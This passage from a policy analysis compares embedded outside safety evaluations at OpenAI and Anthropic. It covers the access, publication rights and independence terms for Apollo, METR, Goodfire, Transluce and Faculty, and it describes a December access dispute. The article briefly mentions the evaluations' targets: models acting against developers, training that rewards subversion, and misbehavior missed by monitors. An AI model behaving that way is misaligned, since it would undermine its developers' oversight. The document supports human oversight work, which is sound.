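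Conversations with employees have tighter rules. NPR reports that Apollo may talk freely only to people whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Apollo can't publish information from a conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. Apollo could publish this if OpenAI confirmed it or if the logs showed a two-week gap. Otherwise it could say only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something, and explain how that limited its conclusions. Requiring confirmation has some merit, because one engineer can be mistaken and a formal statement by the company is stronger evidence than an informal remark. The requirement to involve OpenAI is harder to defend, because an employee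 who wants to warn Apollo privately would have to accept that the company will find out, and many would keep quiet.

The October dismissals make that more likely. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other OpenAI bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that the handling of their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked for clear procedures for working with outside experts. Written rules about who may talk to Apollo provide some clarity, but they limit conversations instead of making it safer for staff to speak.

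### METR and Goodfire

METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. METR will look for misbehavior, including failures that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from the run. It sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within agreed limits.

Choosing the largest run is a sensible way to limit the scope, because OpenAI can't easily substitute a run it knows went well, and readers know what METR examined. The result won't cover smaller runs, where an experimental reward might cause worse behavior, but METR can easily state that limit. The two organizations have also reached a preliminary agreement on a second assessment, of the monitors that watch OpenAI's models.

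Goodfire's interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, will work on monitoring and debugging training runs. The results are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, though Goodfire also plans to publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, which seems right. The work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but its purpose is not to check OpenAI's claims independently. Mowshowitz also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal is some evidence of independence, but a company that might receive another such offer is in a different position from a nonprofit that takes no payment.

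### Anthropic and Faculty

Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on September 18, the same day as the open letter. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. It will test Anthropic's models and their safeguards, simulate attacks and assess alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such evaluations, but those sums cover more than Faculty's work at Anthropic.

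Anthropic funds the work directly. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company would prefer pooled or government funding but said neither existed yet. The evaluator's parent company, Accenture, also has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it is both a supplier to Anthropic and a major customer.

Four weeks later, Anthropic published its criteria for independent evaluators. They should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large and has many clients, so it could probably lose Anthropic's fees without much trouble, but replacing a tool its programmers use every day would be more disruptive. An Accenture manager may also hesitate to publish a report that alarms clients who bought Claude on Accenture's advice. These ties don't prove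 that Faculty will be lenient, but Anthropic should explain how the agreement meets its own criteria.

In September, Anthropic said many details of how embedded evaluation would work were still undecided. It described the access in broad terms and said that evaluators can report incidents and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Transluce's terms are narrower but much easier to judge, because readers know who approves staff, who decides on requests and which results Transluce can't publish.

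Since October, METR has also had employee-like access at Anthropic, reportedly with no company veto over what it publishes. SecureBio is another of Anthropic's evaluators. In mid-October, Anthropic was in early talks with several more organizations, including Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in. Because of that recent attack, Hugging Face might ask questions that a safety researcher would not.

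### The agreements against the promises

None of OpenAI's four pilots gives evaluators "employee-like access" in the ordinary sense, and Transluce says so about its own pilot. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. A new employee would struggle to do their job without Slack and with permission to speak only to approved colleagues.

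OpenAI responds that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships. It also told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to people not on the approved list. Starting with limited pilots is reasonable, especially when a leak could help a competitor or an attacker, but Altman could have promised limited pilots in September. Korbak called the original pledge "an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI wanted to abandon quietly.

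The agreements satisfy different parts of the open letter. Transluce's is strongest on access to the board, since the Safety and Security Committee gets the whole report and hears complaints directly. It is weaker on freedom to publish because of the rule on internal-only models. The agreement also gives weak protection from retaliation, since none of the terms Transluce lists would stop OpenAI from canceling the 2027 follow-up after a critical report.

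Apollo's questions come closest to the letter's idea of an outsider doing an internal assessor's job, because they cover the stages from training to internal use. Apollo's access to people falls well short of that idea. METR has real freedom at OpenAI, but only within one training run. Goodfire's agreement is furthest from the letter's idea because the work mainly serves the developer, and OpenAI should probably not count it as independent assessment.

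On paper, METR's arrangement at Anthropic is the closest to both the pledge and the letter. Its weakness is that the public may not get to read the most informative evidence. Redactions removed most of that evidence from METR's November assessment of AI research at Anthropic, and wider access inside the company won't prevent that from happening again. Faculty's access sounds equally broad, but its commercial ties make its arrangement harder to reconcile with the letter's condition of independence than METR's.

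### The December dispute

Less than three weeks after OpenAI announced the pilots, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, complained on social media about Apollo's access, writing that OpenAI had understood Apollo's entire assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, reports that Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was also disappointed by what he saw as an attempt to influence OpenAI's decision during their talks.

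EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the pilot's terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. The article's details need some caution because it wrongly describes the question as whether models act against users, when it was whether they act against developers. The word "towards" in the title of Apollo's own announcement is consistent with the report.

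The two statements differ partly because Meinke described the full scope and Chen described the initial access. The list of models, checkpoints and monitoring records in OpenAI's November announcement already described the first stage, so a plan to begin with one part of one training run and add more later would not match it. The word "selected" let OpenAI choose what to include, but the company had promised both public and unreleased models. If Meinke's account is accurate, access to one part of one model's training falls short of that promise even on a generous reading.

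The access would also be too little to assess Apollo's four claims. Evidence from one part of training can't show that the other parts did not reward subversion, or what models did during internal use. In a memo, Nightingale similarly called the access "insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment". Apollo could still produce a useful report about that part of training, but it would have to drop or narrow most of the claims.

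As Faisal explains, OpenAI argues that the US government lacks the expertise to evaluate frontier models and that developers can stay safe by hosting outside organizations. Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had acted on safety and not just talked about it. A dispute over access this early in the pilot weakens both arguments. However, talks were continuing in early December, and OpenAI could still widen the scope.

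Outsiders know about the disagreement because a clause lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limitations of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" rights. Under OpenAI's November 2025 contract excerpts, a tester in Apollo's position might have needed the company's permission to complain. In the reported statements, Chen objected to Meinke's description and timing but did not accuse Apollo of breaking the agreement.

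The clause worked faster than a record of refusals in a final report could have, because Apollo could object while OpenAI still had time to respond. Transluce's readers will probably learn what OpenAI declined to share only after the six weeks, when it is too late to change the pilot. The clause was also more effective because OpenAI had published a list of what it would provide, which anyone could compare with Meinke's sentence.

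Outsiders can't determine who is right because neither side has published the exact scope. OpenAI and its evaluators could avoid this by agreeing on a short public list before work begins, with a codename for each model, the training stages the evaluators may examine, and the date access to each starts. A competitor would learn almost nothing from an entry such as "Model A, all reinforcement learning stages, from December 1."
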